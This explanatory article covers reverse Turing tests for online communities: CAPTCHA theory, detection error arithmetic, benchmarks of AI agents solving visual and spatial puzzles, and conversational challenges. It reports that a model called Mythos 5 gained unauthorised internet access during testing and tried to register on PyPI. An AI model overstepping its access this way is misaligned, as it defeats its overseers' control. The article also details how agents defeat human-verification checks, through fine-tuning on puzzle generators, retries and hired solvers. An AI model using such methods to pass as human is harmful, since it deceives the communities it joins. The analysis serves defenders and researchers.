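# Reverse Turing tests: telling AI agents from people in online communities

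## What the tests decide and how their errors are counted

A reverse Turing test is a procedure, usually automatic, for deciding whether an online user is a person or a machine. The most familiar is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people should find easy and programs hard, such as the distorted words that visitors once had to retype in web forms. Forums, social networks and chat servers adopted these tests to block scripts that opened accounts in bulk. These communities now also face AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, such as a browser, that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. An agent can register, read a thread, post a sensible reply and return the next day to defend it. Whether an operator should object depends largely on whose agent it is, which can't be determined from a test that returns only "person" or "machine".

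### From Turing's game to the CAPTCHA

The name goes back to a parlour game that Turing (1950) described in *Computing machinery and intelligence*. An interrogator in a separate room puts typewritten questions to a man and a woman, known only as X and Y. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then let a machine take the man's part and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The judge is a person, and the test compares error rates over many games, so a single conversation can't decide the result.

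A web service cannot have a person question every visitor. In 1996 the computer scientist Moni Naor, in *Verification of a human in the loop*, proposed having a program do it. Before the service processes a request, the user must answer a problem that is easy for people but that the best known programs fail "on a non-negligible fraction of the instances". Such a test has some value even if programs pass it quite often.

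In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues gave the idea a numerical definition. They credit Naor with the first notions and the search engine AltaVista with the first working system. A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a fraction α of the human population passes it with a probability greater than β. It is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if, in addition, anyone with a program that passes with a probability greater than η could use it to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The test's code must be public, and only the random numbers behind each puzzle stay secret. A test that draws on a secret book of passages does not qualify, because anyone who gets the book can pass without any advance in AI. Many home-made forum questions also rely on secret material in this way.

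Such a test can tell people from programs only if there is a gap between β and η. Repeating the test widens the gap, since a program that passes one round in ten passes two in a row only one time in a hundred. But repetition also rejects more people. Someone who passes 95% of single rounds passes two in a row about 90% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore let the visitor fail a few rounds, and they show that the number of rounds needed grows with 1/(β − η)². If the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 8, the test needs roughly a hundred times as many rounds, which is too many to ask of someone joining a forum.

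They also could not promise that a gap between people and programs would last. They argued that the human brain is itself a program that passes the test, so the most anyone can offer is evidence that another such program is hard to write. They noted that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually, and programs could read distorted text within about fifteen years. The paper calls this a win-win situation because either the test holds or somebody has solved a useful problem, though the second outcome does little to help a moderator.

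From here on, "reverse Turing test" means only a security test that sorts people from machines. The phrase also names a game in which people try to pass for machines, which is why the inventors of the CAPTCHA avoided it. Watt's inverted Turing test differs from both because it tests a program by making it the judge.

### Four questions behind one test

Von Ahn and colleagues open with an example of how easily an operator can test for the wrong thing. In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science, and recorded voters' network addresses to stop anyone from voting twice. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times. Students at MIT wrote their own program the next day. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

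The authors conclude that nobody can trust an online poll unless only humans can vote in it. That seems only partly right. Real students ran both programs, and a handful of them ruined the poll by voting thousands of times. A CAPTCHA would have helped by requiring some human effort for each vote, but a student with a free afternoon could still have voted two hundred times by hand. The poll needed to limit each person to one vote, and a test for being human does that only indirectly.

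An operator who asks for a "bot check" may want the answer to any of these questions:

1. Is the account automated, in the sense that software composes and sends what it posts?
2. Is a person responsible for it, whom moderators can warn or ban?
3. Is that person unique on the forum, or does the same one hold forty other accounts?
4. If an agent is acting, is it authorised, both by an owner to act in their name and by the forum to take part?

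In practice, these questions can have different answers for the same account. A troll who types by hand into forty accounts is neither automated nor unique. A software company's support agent that posts with the moderators' permission is automated, but it has an answerable owner, the company it names in its posts.

Different tools provide evidence about different things. Challenge-response tests set the visitor a task and judge the answer. Process features are measurements of how someone did a task (the order of clicks, the reaction to an error), apart from whether they did it correctly. Both help detect automation, but only for the minute or so that the task lasts, and even a good puzzle doesn't show who is responsible for the visitor. A personhood credential is a digital credential showing that its holder is a person, ideally without showing which person. It can also establish uniqueness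 if the issuer gives each person only one, but it doesn't show who or what is typing. An agent identifier is a label or key by which an agent shows what it is and who answers for it, which helps establish responsibility and authorisation. An attestation is a signed statement, usually rooted in hardware, about which software is running on a machine.

### People, agents and the accounts in between

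Applied to the accounts that a forum actually has, the four questions give a less tidy picture than "human or bot".

| Account | Automated? | Person responsible? | One account per person? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | No | Yes | Usually | Does not arise |
| A person who writes with AI help | Partly: a model drafts, the person posts | Yes | Usually | Depends on the forum's rules about AI text |
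| A personal agent acting for its owner | Yes, some or all of the time | Yes, the owner | Not if the owner runs several | By the owner; perhaps not by the forum |
| An undisclosed agent | Yes | Somebody, out of the moderators' reach | Rarely | Not by the forum |
| A person paid to pass tests for a machine | Not during the test, but afterwards | Not the person who took the test | No | No |

Personal agents were rare enough for operators to ignore until the autumn of 2026, when they became a consumer product. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI had opened Dots, the personal agents inside ChatGPT, to subscribers paying $20 a month, instead of only those on a $100 plan. A Dot browses the web, sends email and makes purchases through the accounts its owner connects. It can now also sign in to websites with ChatGPT's own password manager,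 according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. Meta launched its rival, Muse, in the United States in September. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its owner, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.

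OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an everyday example in which a Dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event its owner is organising and helps rearrange the shifts. Suppose the volunteers coordinate on a chat server where the organiser has had an account for years and types most of her own messages. On Tuesday her Dot signs in with her password and posts a proposed swap. Software wrote that message, but she is still the person responsible for it. A flawless detector would flag the account on Tuesday and clear it on Wednesday, when she is typing again. If the server bans every account the detector flags, it will ban the organiser.

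Muse has controls that address responsibility more directly than any puzzle does. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that each user's agent runs in its own isolated virtual machine. A separate system called Sentinel stands between the agent and the internet, grants time-limited permissions that distinguish reading from writing, and asks the owner before allowing anything consequential. Every action leaves an audit trail. These controls protect the owner, however. A forum receives only clicks and text, and its moderators cannot use the audit trail unless Meta or the owner shares it. The forum also cannot decide whether a comment in one of its threads counts as consequential.

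Personal agents also complicate uniqueness. When Dots launched, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that one owner would soon be able to control several of them. A person could then have several agents on one forum without intending to deceive. A forum that counts people, in polls or reputation scores, has to apply its limit to owners, because a limit of one account per agent would still let one person have several accounts.

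The same software can run a personal agent or an undisclosed one. They differ in whether somebody has declared the agent and will answer for it, which no measurement of clicks or prose style can reveal. People who write with AI help pose a milder version of this problem. For example, a member might draft a post in Portuguese, have a model produce the English, and post it from her own account. A writing detector that flags her would correctly identify the text as machine-written, but it would be wrong to classify her as an agent, because she is a person expressing her own opinion.

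### Four levels of opponent

How well a check works also depends on how hard the agent, or whoever runs it, tries to get past it. Any report of a detection result therefore needs to describe the opponent. Four levels of opponent cover most of the cases that researchers and operators deal with.

The easiest agent to detect is one that does not try to hide. It has no instructions about its identity and may well admit to being an AI if asked. Many personal agents are like this. A check that misses them is unlikely to do better against agents that try to hide.

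The next level is an agent told to pose as a person. It uses the same model and browser as before, with only an instruction added, so this level takes its user almost no effort. The instruction can change what the agent claims about itself, and often its tone and pace, but it leaves the underlying software and most of the agent's abilities unchanged. Since anyone can write such an instruction, a forum with something worth abusing should probably treat this as the normal case.

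Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples, such as people's answers to the same test, until it behaves much as those people do. This requires data, computing power and a model the opponent can train, so it suits those who want many accounts or a few valuable ones. Von Ahn and colleagues assumed an adversary who knows exactly how the test works, which is a sensible assumption about an opponent who fine-tunes.

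Finally, the agent can hand the test to a hired person. The test correctly classifies that person as human, and the agent then takes the account back. Making the puzzle harder for machines doesn't prevent this, and the test flags these accounts only as often as it flags people in general. The main remaining deterrent is the cost of the hired labour, though later checks may also detect the agent from the account's behaviour.

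### Counting the errors

A check can miss an agent or wrongly flag a person as one. The detection rate is the share of agents that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people that it flags. Testers can measure both in a trial by running the check on agents and people whose identity they already know. A trial cannot measure the base rate, which is the share of agents among all of a forum's accounts.

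Take a forum with 100,000 accounts, of which 5% are agents, and a check that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people. (The figures are for illustration.) The check flags 4,500 of the 5,000 agents. It also flags 4,750 of the 95,000 people. Of the 9,250 flagged accounts, then, fewer than half are agents, and a moderator who bans the whole list bans more members than machines. In general:

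share of flagged accounts that are agents = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

where p is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the probability of a test result for an agent divided by its probability for a person, which for a flag in this example is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that an account is an agent are 1 to 19 before the test and 18 to 19, just short of even, after a flag. For an account that the check lets through, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.1, and the odds fall to roughly 1 to 180. The check is therefore much more reliable when it passes an account than when it flags one, which is one reason a forum may want to follow a flag with a different check before banning anybody.

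With the check held fixed, the base rate decides what a flag is worth:

| Base rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

A quiet hobby forum should not ban anyone based on this check, but the check could work well during a raid, when half of the day's new accounts are agents.

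Vendors like to quote accuracy, but that figure hides all this. The check in the example is right for 94.75% of accounts, while one that flagged nobody would be right for 95%.

If 5% of accounts are agents, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for nine in ten flagged accounts to be agents. Small trials cannot establish a rate that low. If a test flags none of 200 people, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, which would mean wrongly flagging about 1,400 people on the example forum. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes a trial of about 600 people with no errors. An average rate also doesn't show how errors differ between groups. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that a person's native language or a sensory disability may affect whether they pass a test, as when a colour-blind visitor faces a puzzle about colours. A forum with many such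 members will have a higher false positive rate than the trial did.

Many detectors return a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which an account is flagged. Researchers often summarise such a detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random agent as more agent-like than a random person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing detectors overall but is a poor guide to performance at any particular threshold. For example, a detector that scores half of all agents above every person and cannot tell the other half from people has an AUC of 0.75. A detector whose scores for agents and people form two overlapping bell curves of equal width can have the same AUC. If the operator sets each to flag 0.5% of people, the first catches half of all agents and the second about 5%. For choosing between products, the detection rate at a false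 positive rate the operator can accept is therefore a more useful measure.

A single detection rate also averages over different kinds of agents, and the mix changes as they adapt. Suppose the check in the example catches 98% of agents that do not hide, 60% of those told to pose as people, 20% of the fine-tuned ones and 5% of those with a hired helper. If these groups make up 85%, 10%, 4% and 1% of the forum's agents, the overall rate is 90%. Once bans begin, the agents that made no effort to hide disappear or start hiding. If the mix becomes 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%, the detection rate falls to 50%, even though the check has not changed. It still wrongly flags 4,750 people, so if the number of agents stays the same, only about a third of flagged accounts are now agents.

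The results also depend on which accounts the testers counted as agents. If 60% of the 4,500 agents in the original example were personal agents whose owners take responsibility for them, and the forum doesn't object to those, then only 1,800 of the flagged accounts, or about one in five, are ones the forum was looking for.

### How many accounts are agents?

Operators looking for a base rate will find figures for the web as a whole. Cloudflare is an internet security company with millions of websites as customers, and its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network is now automated, with agents the fastest-growing part. Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) compares Cloudflare's figure of 57.5% of webpage requests, which has bots overtaking humans in June 2026, with a figure of 53% from the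 French technology group Thales, which dates the change to 2023. Cloudflare's figure also varies by time and place. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* noted that Cloudflare's tracker stood at around 56% in early June after reaching 62% within the week, and that it exceeded 90% for Gibraltar.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview* gives the share of requests for HTML pages, the documents that make up a website's text and layout. A year earlier, FlowingData's *bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) reported a Cloudflare figure of around 30%, apparently for web traffic of every kind. Treating the two figures as a trend would overstate the growth. No provider's data can settle the matter because, as an analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Osmonbekov, no single provider has access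 to activity across the entire web.

Much automated traffic does not come from agents that might join a forum. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* reports that AI bots averaged only 4.2% of requests for HTML pages in 2025, and that other bots were already making more of these requests than people when the year began. Agents that click links and fill in forms have certainly multiplied since. Osmonbekov cites the security firm HUMAN Security for a rise of 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold, though the percentage does not show the starting level. In the same data, crawlers that gather text for training models, which do not open accounts or argue in threads, still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

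Requests are a poor proxy for visitors in any case. An engineer in IBM's *The web's top user?* says that one question to a research agent may set off about 20 searches. Suppose 5% of a site's visitors are agents and each requests 20 pages for every page a person opens. The agents then produce 51% of the requests. Agents can therefore generate most of a site's traffic at the 5% base rate in the example above, or at a lower rate if each makes more requests.

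A forum has to estimate its own base rate. Moderators can examine a random sample of accounts closely, but this is slow and leaves them unsure about the best-hidden agents. They can also calculate the base rate from the share of all accounts that the check flags, q, as (q − F) / (D − F), where D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. In the example, q is 9.25% and the formula gives the correct 5%. The estimate is only as accurate as D and F, and F matters most when agents are few. Osmonbekov mentions a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems misfired on real traffic and partially blocked between 7% and 15% of it. Those are not rates per account and may not carry over to forums, but they give some idea of how far the true false positive rate could be from the assumed 5%. If it were 7%, the same 9,250 flags would imply a base rate of 2.7%. If it were 9.25%, the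 estimate would be zero, because the check would flag as many accounts on a forum with no agents.

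## Visual and interactive puzzles

A CAPTCHA depends on a problem that programs cannot yet solve, so each advance in AI can make a type of puzzle ineffective. This has already happened to distorted text, image grids and sliders. Designers have since turned to puzzles about three-dimensional space and movement, but by November 2026 the best model could solve about three quarters of one large set of them.

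### How the older puzzles fell

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted text that the character-recognition software of the time could not read. According to *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), they became ineffective when convolutional neural networks, a type of image-recognition model, could read the text more accurately than people. General-purpose models can now read such text without special training. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of conventional puzzle, and four of the models transcribed every text puzzle correctly.

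Google's reCAPTCHA v2 used pictures instead. Visitors pick out every square of a grid that shows an object such as a traffic light or a bicycle. Earlier programs had solved 68–71% of these puzzles. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes a program that solved 100%. It often had to solve several in a row before Google's system let it through, with a median of nine in one series of runs. The researchers found no significant difference between the number of puzzles the program needed and the number people needed. In that series the program got through twenty times, after which the system kept serving new puzzles until the researchers gave up at about 200. They also found evidence that the system relies heavily on cookies and browsing history, which it can score without any puzzle.

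In a slider puzzle, the visitor drags a piece of a picture until it fills a gap. Song and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98.25% of sliders and averaged 90.0% across all ten kinds of puzzle they tested. Other models did worse, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 68.5% of the sliders. On the five kinds that had a harder version, finer tolerances and more confusing pictures lowered Opus 4.6's score to 62%, though harder puzzles help an operator only if people can still solve them. Scores fell further when correct answers counted only if the mouse movements were also plausible.

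Some puzzles can also be solved by a program much simpler than a language model. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a study of puzzles in which the visitor rotates part of a photograph until it lines up with the rest. Two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences wrote a script that used decades-old image processing and solved all ten test puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and solved seven. GPT-4o and Grok solved one each. The trial was small, but a chatbot's failure to solve a new puzzle is not enough for an operator to conclude that the puzzle is safe.

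Vendors had meanwhile added small logic games, such as Bingo, in which the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row. Liu and colleagues found that leading models solved Bingo 80–90% of the time, and that the best ones never failed at a game of picking out an animal. They think agents do well at such games because each breaks down into short steps that an agent can check on the screen before continuing.

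### Puzzles about space and movement

Researchers then looked for abilities that models still lacked. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) tests spatial reasoning by generating multiple-choice questions of seven types, such as which cube a flat pattern folds into, or what a figure in a scene can see. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 31.0% correctly. Random guessing would get 21.4%, which is a weakness of the multiple-choice format.

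Human accuracy on these questions is less clear. The preprint gives 99.8% in one table and 89.5% in another, so an operator could be turning away one person in 500 or about one in ten. Sixty people answered a set of 70 questions with 30 seconds for each, and the authors counted a question as passed if at least two people got it right. This measure shows that the questions are answerable, but not how likely a given visitor is to pass.

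In Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, Liu and colleagues replaced multiple choice with 27 types of interactive puzzle. Some require the visitor to combine evidence over time, for example to recognise a shape visible only when the picture moves. Others require dragging pieces or remembering a count from one step to the next. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average. The best agent, running GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9% at a cost of about $3,100.

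This gap is far wider than any other in this section, but part of it comes from how the authors chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and fairly strong model, passed less than 30% of a pilot set while people passed more than 90%. This is a reasonable way to build a defence, but it suits the puzzles to the weaknesses of models from early 2026, which later models may not share. Some puzzle types are also easier for models than the average suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60% of one type, a static jigsaw, and an attacker who can reload the page can keep doing so until that type comes up.

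The software around the model also affects the score. On a smaller set of the same puzzles, Opus 4.5 scored between 0% and 4.4%, depending on which program connected it to the browser. In one failure, the agent had to drag jigsaw pieces but pressed the submit button without ever trying to drag them. Several of the puzzles also depend on animation or timed clicks, which an agent that sees only occasional screenshots cannot follow, however capable its model is. A developer could fix that by giving the agent more frequent screenshots.

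### TuringSpace

The largest set of spatial puzzles so far comes from Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, released on 20 November 2026. It has 125 tasks and leaves out timing and motion, so that an agent working from screenshots can see everything it needs. The player clicks and drags on a web page, looks at the result and carries on, and finally presses a button to submit. There are 25 tasks for each of five abilities:

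- reading spatial relations in a fixed scene, such as which object is behind another;
- imagining a change that the page never shows, such as a fold or a rotation;
- moving or aligning objects and correcting each move after seeing its result;
- planning several moves ahead, where a wrong move can lead to a dead end;
- following or predicting how a scene changes over up to 16 frames, which the player advances one at a time.

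Each task is a program that produces a new puzzle from a random number, called a seed, and a pool of photographs, textures and 3D models. In the paper's notation, task τ turns a seed z and a pool M into

G_τ(z, M) = (s₀, q, C, a*)

where s₀ is the starting page, q the instruction, C a checker that decides whether the final state is correct, and a* a sequence of actions that solves the puzzle. A new seed changes the objects, the layout, the viewpoint and the solution, but not the ability that the task tests.

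A coding agent, Claude Code, wrote the programs, and every task then had to pass three checks. First, software generated 100 instances and confirmed that each displayed properly, that its stored solution worked, and that doing nothing or clicking at random almost never passed. This removes most of the lucky passes that a multiple-choice test allows. Next, Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the task once, and the authors searched the record for shortcuts that avoid spatial understanding. Finally, two authors played the task to confirm that it was easy and unambiguous.

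In the main test, each of 16 models attempted 375 puzzles, three from every task. The instructions told the models that the user had authorised them to solve CAPTCHAs, so the scores measure ability, not willingness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, solving 74.1% of the puzzles, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 57.9%. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3, solved 32.0%. People solved 94.1%, taking 33 seconds on average.

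The gap between forum members and a determined attacker's agent may be about half the 20 points these figures suggest, or less. The human players were three of the paper's authors. They had not built or reviewed the tasks, but they work in the field, played without a time limit and each took a different seed. Ordinary members, on phones and in a hurry, would probably do worse. Astra could also do better than its 74.1%, which it scored at medium reasoning effort. At the highest setting it reached 83.2% on one of the three seeds, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% at its lowest setting to 74.4% at its highest.

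Ding and colleagues also sorted 380 failures of the three strongest models by cause. The models misread the screenshot in 57.1% of cases, most often by misjudging depth. They reasoned incorrectly in 35.5% and skipped a frame that held the answer in the remaining 7.4%. No failure came from clicking in the wrong place. In February, Liu and colleagues had blamed much of the trouble on clumsy handling of the page, but this no longer caused the strongest models to fail on these tasks, so designers can't rely on it to stop agents.

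### Why a puzzle generator is also a training set

An operator needs fresh puzzles for every visitor, since an attacker could memorise the answers to a fixed collection. A program can generate these puzzles, but it must also produce the correct answers so that the operator can mark responses. Anyone who has the program can therefore run it thousands of times and collect puzzles with their solutions to train a model.

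Ding and colleagues measured how much this helps by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters that initially solved 1.6% of the test puzzles. They ran each task program on 500 seeds (200 for the frame-by-frame tasks, which take more steps), replayed the stored solutions, and trained the model on the resulting 55,000 demonstrations. Its score rose to 33.1%, slightly above that of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The training puzzles used different seeds and pictures from the test puzzles, so the model had not memorised answers. Both sets came from the same 125 tasks, however, so the experiment represents an attacker who has the operator's generator.

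The skill carried over to other puzzles, though less strongly. On two sets of conventional CAPTCHAs whose puzzle types do not appear in TuringSpace, the trained model improved from 56.4% to 73.6% and from 26.9% to 36.9%. But an agent built specifically to solve conventional CAPTCHAs scored only 1.6% on TuringSpace, so a new kind of puzzle can still defeat solvers trained on older ones, at least for a while.

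An operator who publishes a puzzle generator, as von Ahn and colleagues' definition requires, now gives attackers unlimited puzzles with answers to train on. Keeping the generator private only slows attackers, who can still collect puzzles from the live site and work out the answers some other way. Researchers now build their own generators to train solvers. *CaptchaMind* (2026) introduced 16,000 generated puzzles of eight kinds because earlier collections were too small for this.

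### What the scores mean for a forum

If a forum put a TuringSpace puzzle on its sign-up page and allowed one attempt, it would turn away 5.9% of people and 25.9% of Astra's attempts. Astra is only 4.4 times as likely to fail as a person. If 5% of visitors were agents, as in the example forum above, about four in five of those turned away would be people.

Changing the rules helps less than an operator might hope:

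| Rule | People turned away | Astra's attempts turned away | Share of those turned away who are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One puzzle, one attempt | 5.9% | 25.9% | 19% |
| One retry with a new task | 0.3% | 6.7% | 50% |
| Three instances of one task, all solved | 15.2% | 41.6% | 13% |
| Three different tasks, all solved | 16.7% | 59.3% | 16% |
| One frame-by-frame task, one attempt | 5.3% | 48.0% | 32% |

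(The last column assumes that 5% of visitors are agents and that all of them perform like Astra. The rows for the retry and for three different tasks assume independent attempts.)

Allowing a retry makes the test bearable for people, but it also lets through about 93% of Astra's attempts. Requiring three solved instances of a task catches more agents, but it turns away about 15% of people and still lets through 58% of Astra's attempts. The human figure for three instances combines results from three different players, so it only roughly indicates how one person would do.

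Astra's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. It solved 278 of the 375 instances, and it solved all three instances of 73 of the 125 tasks (58.4%), compared with about 41% expected if its failures were spread randomly across tasks. A forum that requires three solved puzzles should draw them from different tasks, which turns away 59% of Astra's attempts instead of 42% and hardly any more people. If the forum allows a retry, a new instance of the same task is safer. The results imply that Astra would pass within two tries 82–88% of the time, compared with 93% if the second try used a new task.

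Choosing tasks that models often fail helps more. On the frame-by-frame tasks, Astra solved 52.0% and people 94.7%, so a forum that served only those would turn away nearly half of Astra's attempts without turning away more people. Liu and colleagues selected tasks the same way, with the same drawback that the selection has to be repeated for each new model. Here the operator has only 25 tasks to choose from, and a solver can practise on them.

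The puzzles are still useful against weaker agents. Kimi K3 fails 68% of the time when given a single attempt, making it more than eleven times as likely as a person to fail. Even so, if 5% of visitors were Kimi K3 agents, most of the visitors turned away would be people.

### The argument from cost

hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs and so has an interest in defending them, argued on its blog in February that a CAPTCHA slows attackers down and raises their costs even when AI can solve some of the puzzles. It said that it uses many kinds of puzzle at once and quickly drops or changes any kind that programs begin to solve. It also pointed to attacks that send only a few requests through each of millions of home internet connections, which filters based on network addresses mostly miss. By its own figures, sites that adopt its enterprise product regularly see attack traffic fall by 70–90%.

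The argument about cost is sound for spammers who need ten thousand accounts and earn little from each, since a small charge per account may make them give up. The 70–90% figure is harder to judge. hCaptcha gives no method for it, and the product combines puzzles with invisible checks, so the puzzles may account for much or little of the fall. The figure also doesn't include the people whom the puzzles turned away. Constant change is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports a simulation in which a solver recovered from every monthly change over a year.

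An episode that Anthropic published in September 2026 gives defenders of puzzles better support. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, gained unauthorised access to the internet during testing and tried to open an account on PyPI, an index of Python software. The sign-up page had a CAPTCHA. According to a press account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the model had to find the shape that did not match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly, doubting each conclusion, until the puzzle expired and it had to start over. At one point it failed to recognise that the puzzle had opened in a new window.

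That was one model attempting one sign-up, and a model that fails a quarter of the time will regularly produce such scenes. Schneier compared this case with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had cleared all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHAs, and found it "hard to know what to believe". The two stories are easier to reconcile given the TuringSpace results, in which strong models solve one instance of a task and fail the next. Ding and colleagues found similar circling when they read the reasoning behind 293 failures of three open-weight models. The models questioned their decisive mistake in 89% of the failures but gave it up in under 8%. In one case, Kimi K3 worked out that a falling crate would land on a blue block, stated this as its new conclusion, and then reasoned its way back to the teal block it had chosen before.

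The expiry also suggests that a time limit would be an easy defence. In February, models at high reasoning settings needed between 16 and 77 minutes for a single Next-Gen puzzle, and no forum has to wait that long. A limit is less effective against a model that solves puzzles quickly and accurately. Astra wrote only 319 tokens of reasoning per TuringSpace attempt, while Kimi K3 wrote about 24,000 and did far worse.

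Attackers can hire people to solve puzzles, which limits how much any puzzle can cost them. Solving services are not new, and Kharlamova and colleagues cite a 2010 study of their economics. Assume, for illustration, that a worker earns $3 an hour and needs 33 seconds per puzzle, like the players in TuringSpace. That makes about 109 attempts an hour and, at a 94% success rate, a price of roughly 3 cents per solved puzzle, or $30 for a thousand accounts. The attacker never has to pay more than this, however hard the puzzle becomes for machines. The operator can raise the price only by making the puzzle slower for people, which also takes more of every genuine member's time. Two minutes of puzzles would still cost the attacker only about 11 cents per account.

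### What puzzles cost the members

At 33 seconds per puzzle, a thousand genuine sign-ups take people about nine hours in total, and requiring three solved puzzles triples that. Such averages do not transfer well from one site to another. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) followed more than 3,600 people using reCAPTCHA v2 over 13 months and found that solving times differed between creating an account and recovering a password, and also varied with level of education. It concluded that websites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2 and similar technology. A quicker puzzle is also not necessarily less annoying. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles and found that solving time and people's opinion of a puzzle were not always correlated.

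Some people cannot do the puzzles at all. A blind member can't judge which of two chairs stands in front, and someone with a tremor may know where a jigsaw piece goes but be unable to drag it there. The 5.9% from TuringSpace comes from three researchers, so it doesn't show how these members would do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled users disproportionately, and suggest offering other formats and adjusting the difficulty. A time limit helps against slow models but makes the puzzles harder for anyone who needs longer.

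Sites usually offer an audio version for people who can't use a visual puzzle, but attackers can choose it too. Plesner and colleagues mention an earlier machine-learning system that solved up to 71% of audio CAPTCHAs, and say that reCAPTCHA therefore limits how many of them a user can solve. That limit also restricts people who depend on audio. For spatial puzzles, there is no obvious way to turn a folded cube or a moving scene into sound. A forum that uses them needs a way to join without a puzzle, such as manual approval by a moderator, and should expect agents to apply that way too.

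## Questions put to a suspected agent in conversation

A moderator who suspects an account in a chat channel or comment thread can ask it a question. The question can come at any time, so an agent that hired someone to solve its sign-up puzzle may still have to answer without help. Questions that exposed most chatbots in 2024 now expose few of the leading models, though some of these questions still expose cheaper models.

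### Explicit and implicit challenges

*Are You Human?* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky, 2024) describes the procedure as a game with four moves. The suspect sends an opening message, the defender replies with a challenge, the suspect answers, and the defender or a program decides whether the suspect is a person or a model.

An explicit challenge is a question with a checkable answer that people should get right more often than models, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". An implicit challenge is a message designed to make a model drop its human role by following an instruction. For example, a tester might ask a supposed car salesman to reply in base64, an encoding that few people can write by hand.

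Letter counting worked because language models do not read letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a model receives text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 4 31B, which received "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared" and counted 11 letters instead of 10. When models answered without step-by-step reasoning, they counted the letters of English words correctly 97.7% of the time for words of one token, but only 46.2% of the time for words of six or more tokens.

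Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to tokens. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, and in *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) found that word length and the number of letters to count explained errors better than tokenisation did. Larni and colleagues controlled for length by using random strings, which break into smaller tokens. Most comparisons showed no clear difference, but when there was one, the random strings were nearly always easier. Whatever the cause, a model that first spells the word out letter by letter avoids most of the problem.

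Implicit challenges exploit models' training to follow instructions. A chatbot poses as a human because its operator instructed it to, and a later message can contain a competing instruction. Some models then follow the new instruction and drop the role. People mostly react to such messages with confusion or annoyance.

### What the early studies found

*Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proposed detecting chatbots with a single question, a method called FLAIR. One type of question gives a rule for replacing letters, such as one that turns "peach" into "mango", and asks for the result. Another asks how many islands a small grid map contains, and others use ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). Ten people answered ten questions of each type.

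| Question | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 reasoning step by step | GPT-4 writing Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a string | 100% | 21% | 33% | 100% |
| Replace letters by a rule | 100% | 8% | 56% | 100% |
| Count islands on a map | 100% | 7% | 10% | 100% |
| Turn ASCII art upright | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

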